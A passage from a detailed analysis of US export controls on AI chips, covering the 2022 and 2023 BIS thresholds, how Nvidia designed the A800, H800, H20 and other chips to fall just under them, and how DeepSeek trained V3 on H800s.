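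Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the control also left out the fastest gaming cards, which reached the arithmetic limit but not the data exchange limit, and network switches, which move a great deal of data but do little arithmetic. In the lower tier, 3A991.p, BIS instead included any chip that reached either the arithmetic limit or the data exchange limit.

### Which chips of 2022 met the test

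The table applies both conditions to chips that companies were selling or about to sell in 2022. The AMD figures and many of the Nvidia figures are commonly quoted specifications. The last column is a classification based on these figures, not a ruling by BIS.

| Chip | Bits × TOPS | Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s | Result under the October 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4992 | 600 | Covered |
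| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 15,832 | 900 | Covered |
| AMD MI250X | about 6130 | up to 800 | Covered |
| AMD MI100 | about 2950 | about 280 | Not covered, below both limits |
| Nvidia A30 | 2640 | 200 | Not covered, below both limits |
| Nvidia V100 | about 2000 | 300 | Not covered, below both limits |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5285 | 64 | Not covered, below the interconnect limit |

*NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the V100, the A100's predecessor, with 640 Tensor Cores running at 1.53 billion cycles per second. Each core does 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, so the chip performs about 125 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of about 2000. The A100 has 432 Tensor Cores and a slower clock, but each core does four times as much per cycle.

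Most chips in the table meet both conditions or neither. The exception is the RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022. It has a higher arithmetic score than the A100 but can exchange data with other chips only through its PCIe slot. The Council on Foreign Relations described the rule as a ban on all AI chips "equal to or more capable" than the A100, a description that is too broad if capability means peak arithmetic. Nvidia soon avoided the rule in the same way with the A800 and H800, versions of its data center chips with slower links.

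The MI250X contains two processor dies in one package. Each has a score of about 3060, so the product reaches 4800 only if both dies count. AMD's statement that the MI250X needed a license is consistent with adding the two scores, but it doesn't prove that both dies count, because the letter may have named the product.

The A100 was a sensible reference in 2022. It had been on the market since 2020, and by the spring of 2022 other makers of AI chips had "tried and failed" for two years to surpass it, according to Gwennap's *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead*. The H100 tripled the A100's peak performance but was not yet generally available. If BIS had set the limit at the H100's level, Chinese companies could have kept buying the A100, on which developers elsewhere were training their largest models. A limit at the V100's level would have covered many older and smaller products, including the MI100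 and A30 if BIS had lowered the interconnect limit far enough.

### What BIS said about its choice

In the parts of the 2022 rule that introduce 3A090, BIS explained why it wanted to restrict advanced chips, but it did not explain why the limits should be 600 and 4800 or mention the A100. It asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted, which suggests that it did not regard the numbers as final.

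Kendler was no more specific. The briefing described the limits as "very high-performance thresholds" and said BIS had designed the measures to apply only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". Asked which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler said the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. Another question named the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X as the subjects of the August letters. Kendler said BIS could not comment on whether it had issued specific letters.

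The briefing said the general aim was to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" over China in advanced chips. That aim might justify a strict limit, but it does not determine a specific number.

### The evidence that the A100 was the template

The most direct evidence is Nvidia's filing, in which the company described both thresholds as "roughly equivalent" to the A100. Nvidia had received the government's notice, had a legal duty to describe it accurately to investors, and wrote its description before anyone outside the government and the affected companies knew what the October rule would contain. But the wording is Nvidia's paraphrase, and the company may have been summarizing numbers that the government had chosen in some other way.

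The specifications make that less likely, because the A100 was close to both limits at once. Nvidia had also already named it as the reference for both. Either match alone could be a coincidence, since 300 and 600 are round numbers. Intel's Gaudi2, an AI chip launched in May 2022, also had 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, from 24 Ethernet ports at 100 gigabits per second each.

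The chips on either side of the limit are further evidence that it was based on the A100. Of the four chips named in the question to Kendler, the A100 has the lowest arithmetic score, and none of the others has slower links. The MI100, which AMD believed was exempt, has a score of about 2950. BIS could have put the arithmetic limit anywhere between about 2950 and 4992 and still separated the same AMD and Nvidia products. It chose 4800, near the top of that range. This is equivalent to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the highest multiple of 50 trillion that still includes the A100.

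This pattern has two plausible explanations. BIS may have judged that the A100's performance was the level at which a chip became a security concern. Or it may have started with a list of products whose export it wanted to stop, and then chosen round numbers just below the specifications of the weakest, the A100. The second explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the letters named products before the rule set out a general test.

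BIS set another limit close to the A100's value in 2023. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that the performance density limit in that year's rule, 5.92, is slightly below the A100's 6.04. The margin is about 2 percent, narrower than the one for arithmetic speed. The 2023 limit doesn't prove how BIS chose the 2022 thresholds, but a third close match with the same chip makes coincidence unlikely.

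## Why the interconnect limit was dropped

Under the October 2022 text, Nvidia could take a chip out of 3A090 by slowing its links to other chips, without reducing its arithmetic speed. It did this with the A800 and the H800, and offered both in China. In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition, so that a TPP of 4800 or more was enough on its own to put a chip under 3A090.

When a control covers only chips that meet two conditions, a designer can escape it by missing whichever one does less harm to the product. A chip with an interconnect bandwidth of 599 gigabytes per second could have had any arithmetic speed without being controlled. To get the H100 below the 4800 threshold, Nvidia would have had to remove about 70 percent of its peak speed, which is most of what customers pay for, while slowing its links was a much smaller loss.

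### What Nvidia changed in the A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on November 7, 2022, a month after BIS announced 3A090. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reports that a Chinese distributor listed it with a chip-to-chip rate of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter. It could move this quickly because the government had told it about the coming thresholds in August. Nvidia also said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. This mattered because BIS had included chips "programmable to have" the higher rate.

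The H800 followed in March 2023. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users. Nvidia did not publish the specifications, but the Taipei Times (2023) reported in May that Reuters had seen a data sheet listing an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
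|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |

The lower rate corresponds to eight NVLink connections, instead of 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100. Nvidia stayed well below the limit even if the PCIe slot counts toward the total, which brings the A800 to 464 GB/s and the H800 to about 528 GB/s.

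Nvidia didn't change the H800's peak 16-bit and 8-bit speeds or its memory bandwidth, but it did reduce the chip's 64-bit speed. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute both this and the interconnect reduction to regulatory compliance. 3A090 doesn't explain the 64-bit reduction, since the H100's 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second gives a score of only 4288, below the threshold. A more likely reason is the separate supercomputer control in the 2022 rule, which applied to installations capable of 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within a limited space. A few thousand H100s would reach that figure, but it would take around 100,000 H800s at their commonly quoted speed of about one trillion operations per second each.

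### How much slower links delay training

Suppose a training step on a group of H100s takes 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of data exchange over NVLink. H800s do the arithmetic just as fast, but the exchange takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long, or 0.45 seconds. If the chips finish the arithmetic before they start the exchange, the step takes 25 percent longer, 1.25 seconds instead of 1.

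If they can do both at once, the step takes only as long as the slower activity. That is 0.8 seconds on either chip, so the slower links add no time. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures.

| Arithmetic + exchange on H100s, seconds | Exchange on H800s, seconds | Step time without overlap, H100 → H800 | Step time with full overlap, H100 → H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 + 0.1 | 0.225 | 1.00 → 1.125 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
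| 0.8 + 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.675 | 1.00 → 1.375 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.00 → 1.625 | 0.5 → 1.125 |

With full overlap, H800s are as fast as H100s as long as the exchange on H100s takes less than about 44 percent of the arithmetic time. Beyond that point, the exchange determines how long the H800s take. In the last row, they take more than twice as long as the H100s, a larger relative penalty than without overlap.

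Chips can overlap communication with computation when they have work that doesn't depend on the results being sent. When each chip trains a full copy of the model on different examples, it computes the weight corrections layer by layer, starting from the last, and can send one layer's corrections while it computes those for the layer before. Overlap is harder with tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the multiplications of a single layer. The chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer, so they wait unless they have another batch of data to work on.

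The published estimates from 2023 are consistent with this. Naveen Rao, then head of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train models on limited hardware, told Reuters to expect a slowdown of 10 to 30 percent. If the chips never compute while exchanging data, that would mean H100s spend about 8 to 24 percent of each training step exchanging data over NVLink. Another industry source gave a more pessimistic example, in which a training run takes twice as long and costs $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought Alibaba or Baidu could pay the difference.

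Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. This shows that the H800 was a large improvement on what Tencent had, but not how far it was behind the H100.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours:

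- 2.664 million for the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which took less than two months
- 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle
- 5,000 for the final tuning

DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus a separate expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. However, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another. Communication took about as long as computation, so if the chips had not done both at once, they would have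 spent roughly half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule it called DualPipe. It divided the layers among groups of chips and fed small batches of data in from both ends, so that a chip could compute on one batch while another batch's tokens were in transit. The company says this hid nearly all of the communication between experts. In exchange, DeepSeek had to keep two copies of the model's weights and give 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to handling traffic. If arithmetic speed falls in proportion, an H800 with 112 blocks left still has a TPP of about 13,400, nearly three times the limit.

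DeepSeek also reduced the traffic itself. It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved the volume in that direction. It also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips within that server. Without this restriction, a token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would have crossed the network eight times, so the worst case was cut in half.

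Not all of this was a response to the H800's slower links. Most of the expert traffic that DeepSeek worked to hide went between servers over InfiniBand, a network that gives each chip 50 gigabytes per second in each direction and that Nvidia had not slowed. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the company fitted eight fast network cards per server to compensate for the weaker NVLink. But Nvidia's own H100 servers have eight cards of the same speed, so a cluster of H100s would have had much the same bottleneck.

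The clearest effect of the slower NVLink was that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it was inefficient at the lower bandwidth. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so the total effect of the slower links is unknown. As a rough guide, Rao's upper estimate of 30 percent would mean that H100s could have done the work in about 2.14 million chip-hours, saving roughly $1.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

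There is also some evidence that limiting the number of chips mattered more than limiting the links between them. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### BIS's reasons in October 2023

BIS made its decision more than a year before DeepSeek released V3, so V3 can only support that decision in hindsight. In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had continued to study the controls after 2022, using open-source reporting, public comments and information from the intelligence community, and had learned that certain additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it already controlled. BIS gave no measurements. A slowdown of 10 to 30 percent would fit that phrase, but BIS did not say it relied on this estimate.

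BIS said in a summary of the rule that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter because of public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes an official saying that the new parameters would restrict the H800 and the "A880", evidently the A800. Another official described the new test as a "bright line" that a chip crosses by exceeding either the existing performance limit or a limit on performance density, which BIS added to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

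The A800 and H800 moved from the lower tier, 3A991.p, into 3A090.a without any change to their hardware, because a chip's classification no longer depended on the speed of its links.

The rule also covered chips that Nvidia had never slowed down for China. The technology newspaper DigiTimes lists the L40S and RTX 4090 among the affected products. Neither has NVLink, so the 2022 test had not covered them.

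### The conflicting reply to Topic 21

One passage in the 2023 rule appears to contradict this. A commenter (Topic 21) asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the 2022 rule's term for interconnect bandwidth, and to explain how to calculate it. BIS answered that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090".

Paragraphs .a and .b of the final text of 3A090 use only TPP and performance density, and none of the four new technical notes mentions a transfer rate. That parameter remains only in 3A991.p. BIS's summary also contradicts the reply, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the revised entry as having dropped the parameter.

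Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, not the discussion of comments printed before it, so interconnect bandwidth does not affect whether a chip falls under 3A090.a or .b. BIS may have written the reply for an earlier draft and failed to update it. It may instead have been thinking of 3A991.p, but that is less likely because the reply names 3A090. The rest of the reply is about replacing the old arithmetic measure with TPP, which the commenter had not asked about.

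### The case for the original limit

The two-part test was easy to avoid, but it had a reasonable aim. It restricted chips suited to large clusters while still allowing uses that need only one chip, such as gaming, graphics work or running a small model. A chip industry executive who had discussed the rules with regulators told Reuters that the regulators wanted to "degrade China's capability" over time without immediate disruption. Part of the strategy was to avoid a shock that would make Chinese companies abandon American chips and put more effort into developing their own.

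A fixed limit on link speed would also have become more restrictive as chips improved. The A800 had a third less interconnect bandwidth than the A100, and the H800 had 56 percent less than the H100. A version of the B200 held to 400 gigabytes per second would have had 78 percent less than the standard chip. Nvidia said that the rule required "an expanding gap between the two markets", and its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap to grow quickly as training requirements doubled every six to 12 months.

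Rao disagreed, saying that developers could get around the limit with better algorithms and that it might not become a real barrier for ten years. DeepSeek's work on V3 supports this view for the H800, but it is weaker evidence about later chips, because faster arithmetic leaves less time to exchange the same amount of data between chips while they compute.

BIS could have kept the two-part test and lowered the interconnect limit, for example to 300. That would have covered the A800 and H800 but not the RTX 4090. However, Nvidia could have slowed the links again, and chips below the new limit would still have had no cap on arithmetic speed. BIS did not say whether it considered this option.

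Without the condition, 3A090 also no longer accounted for link speed, which has become important for running large models as well as training them. DeepSeek uses groups of at least 320 chips to generate V3's output. Zhao and colleagues calculate that moving tokens between the model's experts limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user at InfiniBand's speed of 50 gigabytes per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the theoretical limit is about 1,200.

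Chipmakers no longer had any reason under 3A090 to slow the links between their chips. Nvidia gave the H20 the same interconnect bandwidth as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, which is more than twice the H800's rate. BIS addressed interconnect bandwidth again in 2025, in letters to individual chipmakers.

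## Performance density and the area of the chip

After BIS dropped the interconnect condition, a limit on TPP alone would have left another way around 3A090. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on a single die of 814 square millimeters (mm²). If a designer divided the same circuits among four smaller chips, each would occupy about 204 mm² and have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. Connected by fast links, which 3A090 no longer restricted, the four chips could do much of the work of one H100 using the same amount of silicon.

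BIS responded to this problem in October 2023 with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area. Each of the four small chips has a performance density of 19.4, the same as the H100, because dividing a chip reduces its TPP and its area in proportion. BIS wrote that the measure prevents the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equal restricted ones. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* quotes an official who called these "chiplet workarounds". The phrase is slightly confusing because chiplets usually share a package, in which case their TPPs seem to count together. The official also described buyers stringing chips together in larger quantities, which fits separate chips better.

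### Which silicon counts

In a technical note to 3A090, BIS defines the applicable die area as the total area of logic dies (not memory dies) made with a process that uses "a non-planar transistor architecture".

A transistor is a switch in which an electrode, the gate, controls the current through a channel of silicon. In a planar transistor the channel lies flat and the gate sits on top of it. In a FinFET the channel is a raised fin with the gate on three sides, so the transistor leaks less current and can be smaller. The newest factories make gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors are both non-planar. Intel introduced FinFETs with its 22-nanometer process, and TSMC followed at 16 nanometers and Samsung at 14. TSMC's 28-nanometer process is planar, so a die made on it adds nothing to the applicable area. Nvidia's V100,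 released in 2017, is made on a 12-nanometer FinFET process, so its full die area counts.

BIS likely left out planar dies because counting them would let a chipmaker lower the density cheaply, though BIS did not give this reason itself. A chip with a TPP of 1900 on 300 mm² has a density of 6.3. Adding a 300 mm² die from an old production line to the package, if it counted, would lower the density to just under 3.2 without changing what the chip can do.

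In December 2023 BIS answered several questions about how to measure the area:

- Fast memory (SRAM) on a logic die counts, because the exporter must use the area of the whole die.
- HBM does not count, because it is memory.
- In a package of chiplets, only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors count.
- If a maker stacks logic on logic, the area of every layer counts.

The last answer makes a large difference for AMD's MI325X. By commonly quoted figures, the chip has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, stacked on four dies of about 370 mm² each that handle memory and communication. All twelve dies have FinFETs, so the applicable area is about 2,400 mm² and the performance density is about 8.7. Counting only the bottom layer, which is roughly the stack's footprint, would give a density of about 14. The MI325X falls under 3A090.a either way because of its TPP, but the choice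 of area could change the tier of a smaller stacked chip.

Under the answer on SRAM, designers can lower a chip's performance density by enlarging its on-die memory. The larger memory also speeds up many programs because the chip has to fetch data from outside less often.

BIS did not say whether a separate die containing only SRAM counts as logic. The definition of performance density also doesn't work for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable area would be zero and its density undefined. This could matter only for a planar chip with a TPP of at least 1600, which would be difficult to build.

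A chip's datasheet usually lists its speed but often not its die area. For this reason, *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, could not calculate the density of some chips. BIS told exporters who did not know a chip's density that they could authorize BIS to ask the designer, and that BIS would probably already have the figure.

### The two tiers in square millimeters

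A density limit sets a minimum area for any given TPP. At a TPP of 1600, for example, a chip stays below a density of 5.92 only if its area is more than 1600 ÷ 5.92, or about 270 mm². The table shows the minimum area for other values.

| TPP | Area needed to stay out of 3A090.a, mm² | Area needed to stay out of both .a and .b, mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Any | Any |
| 1600 | More than 270 | More than 500 |
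| 2000 | More than 338 | More than 625 |
| Just under 2400 | More than 405 | More than 750 |
| 2400 | More than 405 | More than 1,500 |
| 3600 | More than 608 | More than 2,250 |
| Just under 4800 | More than 811 | More than 3,000 |
| 4800 or more | No area is enough | No area is enough |

The required area in the last column doubles at a TPP of 2400 because the density limit for 3A090.b drops from 3.2 to 1.6. Standard lithography machines print at most about 858 mm² at once, so no ordinary single die can reach the required 1,500 mm². A chip with a TPP of 2400 or more can therefore avoid both tiers only if its maker combines several dies, and even then the package needs a lot of logic silicon for modest performance.

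A single die of up to 500 mm² avoids both tiers only if its TPP is below 1600. Between 500 and 750 mm², its TPP must be below 3.2 times its area in mm². For any die larger than 750 mm², the limit is 2400.

BIS described the chips in 3A090.a as the most powerful data center chips and the greatest concern. It described those in 3A090.b as less powerful, but still usable for training large AI systems by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". In 2023, BIS created a license exception that let companies ship data center chips in 3A090.b to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection. The exception did not cover data center chips in 3A090.a.

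The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents the American chip industry, objected to this difference in January 2024. It argued that BIS had already treated chips with a TPP below 4800 as less powerful when it exempted those not meant for data centers, so there was no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to deny the exception to a small chip because of its density. The association wanted BIS to extend the exception to all data center chips with a TPP below 4800.

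Two Nvidia cards illustrate the association's complaint. By commonly quoted specifications, the L4 has a TPP of about 1940 on 295 mm², for a density of 6.6, and falls under 3A090.a. The L40 has a TPP of about 2896 on 609 mm², for a density of 4.8, and falls under 3A090.b. The faster card was therefore easier to export to China. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it surprising that BIS blocked the L4 and places the card well below the level that even "China hawks" wanted to restrict.

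BIS's concern about combining chips explains the result. Two L4s have a total TPP of about 3880 on 590 mm², a third more than one L40 on slightly less silicon. But the L4 can exchange only 64 gigabytes per second with other chips, so large groups of them would be poorly suited to training. The argument for a strict density limit is much stronger for a small chip with fast links. Without the interconnect condition, BIS could no longer treat small chips with slow links differently from those with fast links.

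### Where the numbers came from

In the part of the 2023 rule that introduces the new limits, BIS explains why it wanted to measure density, but not how it chose the density limits of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6 or the TPP limits of 1600 and 2400. The specifications of Nvidia's chips suggest an answer, especially when each limit is divided by 16 to express it in 16-bit operations.

| Limit in 3A090 | Equivalent in trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Closest Nvidia chip of the period |
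|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4800 | 300 | A100, with 312 |
| TPP of 2400 | 150 | A30, with 165 |
| TPP of 1600 | 100 | V100, with about 125 |
| Density of 5.92 | 0.37 per mm² | A100, with 0.378 |
| Density of 3.2 | 0.2 per mm² | A30, with 0.1998 |
| Density of 1.6 | 0.1 per mm² | None |

The performance density limit of 5.92 can be derived from the A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 826 mm², or 0.378 trillion per mm². Truncating that figure to 0.37 and multiplying by 16 gives 5.92. Rounding it to 0.38 would have given a limit of 6.08, slightly above the A100's own density of 6.04.

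This derivation is an inference from the arithmetic, and BIS has not confirmed it. The exact fit could be luck, since about one in 16 numbers with two decimals is a multiple of 0.16. But the limit is within 2 percent of the A100's density, and BIS had apparently used the A100 as its reference a year earlier. BIS seems to have started from the A100's actual speed rather than the 4800 limit, because dividing 4800 by the A100's area would have given 5.81.

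The A100's TPP alone was enough to put it in 3A090.a. The density limit matters for a chip built as a fraction of an A100. Half of an A100 would have a TPP of 2496 on 413 mm², and a third would have 1664 on 275 mm². Both would keep the density of 6.04 and fall under 3A090.a. A quarter would have a TPP of 1248, too low to be covered. In effect, BIS extended its A100 standard to chips about a third of the A100's size.

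The link between 3.2 and the A30 is weaker. The A30 uses the same 826 mm² die as the A100 at roughly half the speed, which gives it a density of 3.196. That is about 0.1 percent below 3.2, and the limit applies only to chips at or above it. The A30 still falls under 3A090.b, because its TPP of 2640 makes the lower density limit of 1.6 apply. BIS more likely chose 0.2 and 0.1 as round numbers than set 3.2 to catch the A30. The TPP limits of 2400 and 1600 also look like round fractions of 4800, a half and a third.

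According to CSET, officials may have worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips, and they probably lowered the TPP threshold to 1600 to cover those chips. On its own, that threshold would also have covered discontinued data center chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. CSET infers that BIS added the density limits and the test of a chip's intended use to exclude them.

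The specifications support this account. The V100 has a TPP of about 2000 but a density of only about 2.5, so it falls under neither tier. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that no Nvidia data center chip released before 2019 is subject to the limits, while most from 2020 onward are. However, the density criterion does little to exempt recent gaming cards, because they use small, modern dies. The RTX 4090 has a density of 8.7, and slower cards of its generation are similarly dense. The slower cards stay outside 3A090 because it separately excludes chips not meant for data centers.

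The lower floor also covered some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software. CPUs had become faster at the matrix arithmetic that TPP measures. CSET identified 13 of Intel's Xeon data center CPUs as apparently eligible for the notification route, and three from Tachyum as possibly needing a full license. It was unsure whether BIS had intended to include CPUs.

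### How Nvidia fitted the H20, L20 and L2 to the limits

A week after BIS announced the new rule, Patel and colleagues predicted in *Wafer Wars* that Nvidia could not get around it with another chip for China, even one designed from scratch. They wrote that the density limits would force Nvidia "all the way back to the V100". About two weeks later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of three such chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. They described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density.

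The table compares each chip with the highest TPP its die area allows outside both tiers.

| Chip | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Ceiling for that area | Margin below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2400 | 1.3 percent |
| L20 | 1912 | 609 | 3.14 | TPP of about 1949, from the density limit of 3.2 | 1.9 percent |
| L2 | 1544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1600 | 3.5 percent |

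Different limits constrained the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's large die would have allowed a TPP of about 2600 at a density of 3.2, but with a TPP of 2400 or more, it would have needed a die area of more than 1,500 mm² to stay outside 3A090. The L20's TPP is well below 2400, so Nvidia had to keep its density below 3.2. At a TPP of 1600, the L2 would have had a density of 5.4 and fallen under 3A090.b, so Nvidia kept its TPP below 1600, where density doesn't matter.

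Three chips each fall within 4 percent of a different limit, which is strong evidence that Nvidia designed them around the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* also says that Nvidia reduced their performance to comply. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden-era controls, lists "sliding just under thresholds" as one way companies legally kept selling to China, and criticizes reliance on static criteria.

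Nvidia based the L2, L20 and H20 on existing dies. The L2 uses the same die as the L4, with about 20 percent less TPP. The L20 uses the same die as the L40 and the RTX 4090. The H20 is a slowed-down H100 with 41 percent of its processor blocks switched off. That alone would have left 59 percent of the H100's TPP, but the H20 has only 15 percent, so each remaining block must do matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of the original rate.

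The prediction by Patel and colleagues was also wrong about die area. They had written that Nvidia could not add blank silicon to lower a chip's density "because the regulation accounts for that". BIS excludes planar dies from the area, so adding one to the package would not have lowered the density. But the H20's disabled and slowed-down circuits still count as die area, so they lower its density just as blank silicon would.

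The prediction was close on arithmetic speed. The H20's TPP is only about 18 percent higher than the V100's and less than half the A100's. But the prediction did not account for Nvidia's ability to pair such slow arithmetic with the links and memory of a much newer product.

The H20 also shows that the TPP limit of 1600 is not a general maximum for uncontrolled chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, says the H100 and H200 exceed the TPP thresholds almost tenfold, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the H200 has nine times more processing power than the maximum permitted. Both statements fit a limit of 1600, which is about a tenth of the H200's TPP of 15,832. But for a die as large as the H200's, the limit is just under 2400, and the H200's TPP is about 6.6 times that. The Council also says the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, which is a better guide to the gap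 between the H200 and what Nvidia could sell without a license.

### The cost of larger, less dense chips

The density limits give designers a reason to make chips for China larger than they otherwise would. Designers normally prefer smaller dies, because more of them fit on a wafer and a smaller share are defective. Epoch AI explains that when defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies falls exponentially as the die area grows.

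A chip with a TPP of 1600 needs 271 mm² of die area to stay out of 3A090.a and 501 mm² to stay out of both tiers. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 220 of the smaller dies or 111 of the larger ones. Assuming one defect per 10 square centimeters, about 76 percent of the smaller dies and 61 percent of the larger ones have no defects. A wafer therefore yields about 168 good smaller dies or 67 good larger ones, so each good larger die costs about two and a half times as much to produce.

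The penalty for Nvidia was probably smaller than this. A company can sell a partly defective die if it switches off the faulty blocks, and the H20 needs far fewer working blocks than the H100. Some dies that failed as H100s could therefore have become H20s. But an H20 made from a good die used silicon that could have been an H100.

Huawei, which does not have to fit its chips for the Chinese market to these limits, has moved toward smaller dies. According to Epoch AI, it went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² each in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² each in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because it expected to rely more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less mature.

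The limits make it more expensive for buyers to combine chips, but not impossible. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, which have roughly 5,400 mm² of logic silicon in total, compared with the H100's 814 mm². It also takes more memory, packaging and electricity, and more of the work is moving data between chips. Matching it with L2s would take about ten chips and 3,000 mm².

In principle, a designer could avoid the thresholds more cheaply by keeping each chip's TPP below the floor of 1600. An H100 could be divided into ten chips of about 81 mm², each with a TPP of 1583. They would fall under neither tier despite a density of 19.4, and together they would use no more logic silicon than the original. In practice, each small chip would need its own memory and connections, which don't shrink in proportion, and the ten would have to exchange much more data. These drawbacks may be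 why BIS considered a floor of 1600 low enough, but it did not say so.

American chipmakers are also at a disadvantage if their Chinese competitors can sell denser chips. Patel and colleagues pointed out in *Wafer Wars* that Huawei's Ascend 910, from 2019, was already over the new limits, so a successor made in China would beat anything Nvidia could legally ship there. The Ascend 910 has a TPP of 4096, based on its commonly quoted speed of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its density rather than its total performance puts it over the limits for 3A090.a.

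The Semiconductor Industry Association made a broader version of this argument. It wrote that if controls cover only the most advanced products, a foreign competitor has little commercial reason to invest in catching up. If the controls extend to less powerful products, the competitor gains a much larger market, which can pay for that investment. BIS justified the lower thresholds by arguing that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It also acknowledged in the 2023 rule, in reply to a comment about materials suppliers, that its controls might give Chinese companies a chance to fill gaps in the market, and said it would monitor this and adjust the controls if necessary.

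When BIS explained the density limits, it did not weigh these costs against the benefits. The closest thing to a reason for accepting the costs is Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remark on the October 2023 press call that "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary". A flat TPP limit of 1600 would have been simpler and would have stopped both the H20 and the L20, but it would also have covered the V100 and other older data center chips. A density test let BIS leave those alone and still restrict modern chips of the same speed, but it could not distinguish an old chip from a new one that its maker had slowed down to the same density. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) used simulations to look for the best designs that comply.

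## How a chip is classified in practice

To classify a chip, an exporter needs to know its TPP, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Chip factories often know only what the designer tells them about a chip's performance, so since January 2025 BIS has required them to presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a unless they have specific evidence that it does not.

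### The exclusion for chips outside data centers

Note 2 to 3A090 excludes a chip if its TPP is below 4800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. BIS added the note in October 2023, when it lowered the minimum TPP to 1600, a level that many gaming cards exceed.

Nvidia's L4, a data center card, and its RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, use the same 295 mm² die. Their TPP and performance density are almost the same, and on those numbers alone both would fall under 3A090.a. Note 2 excludes the RTX 4070 but not the L4. BIS said the note was meant to ensure that the lower thresholds would not "increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" over time.

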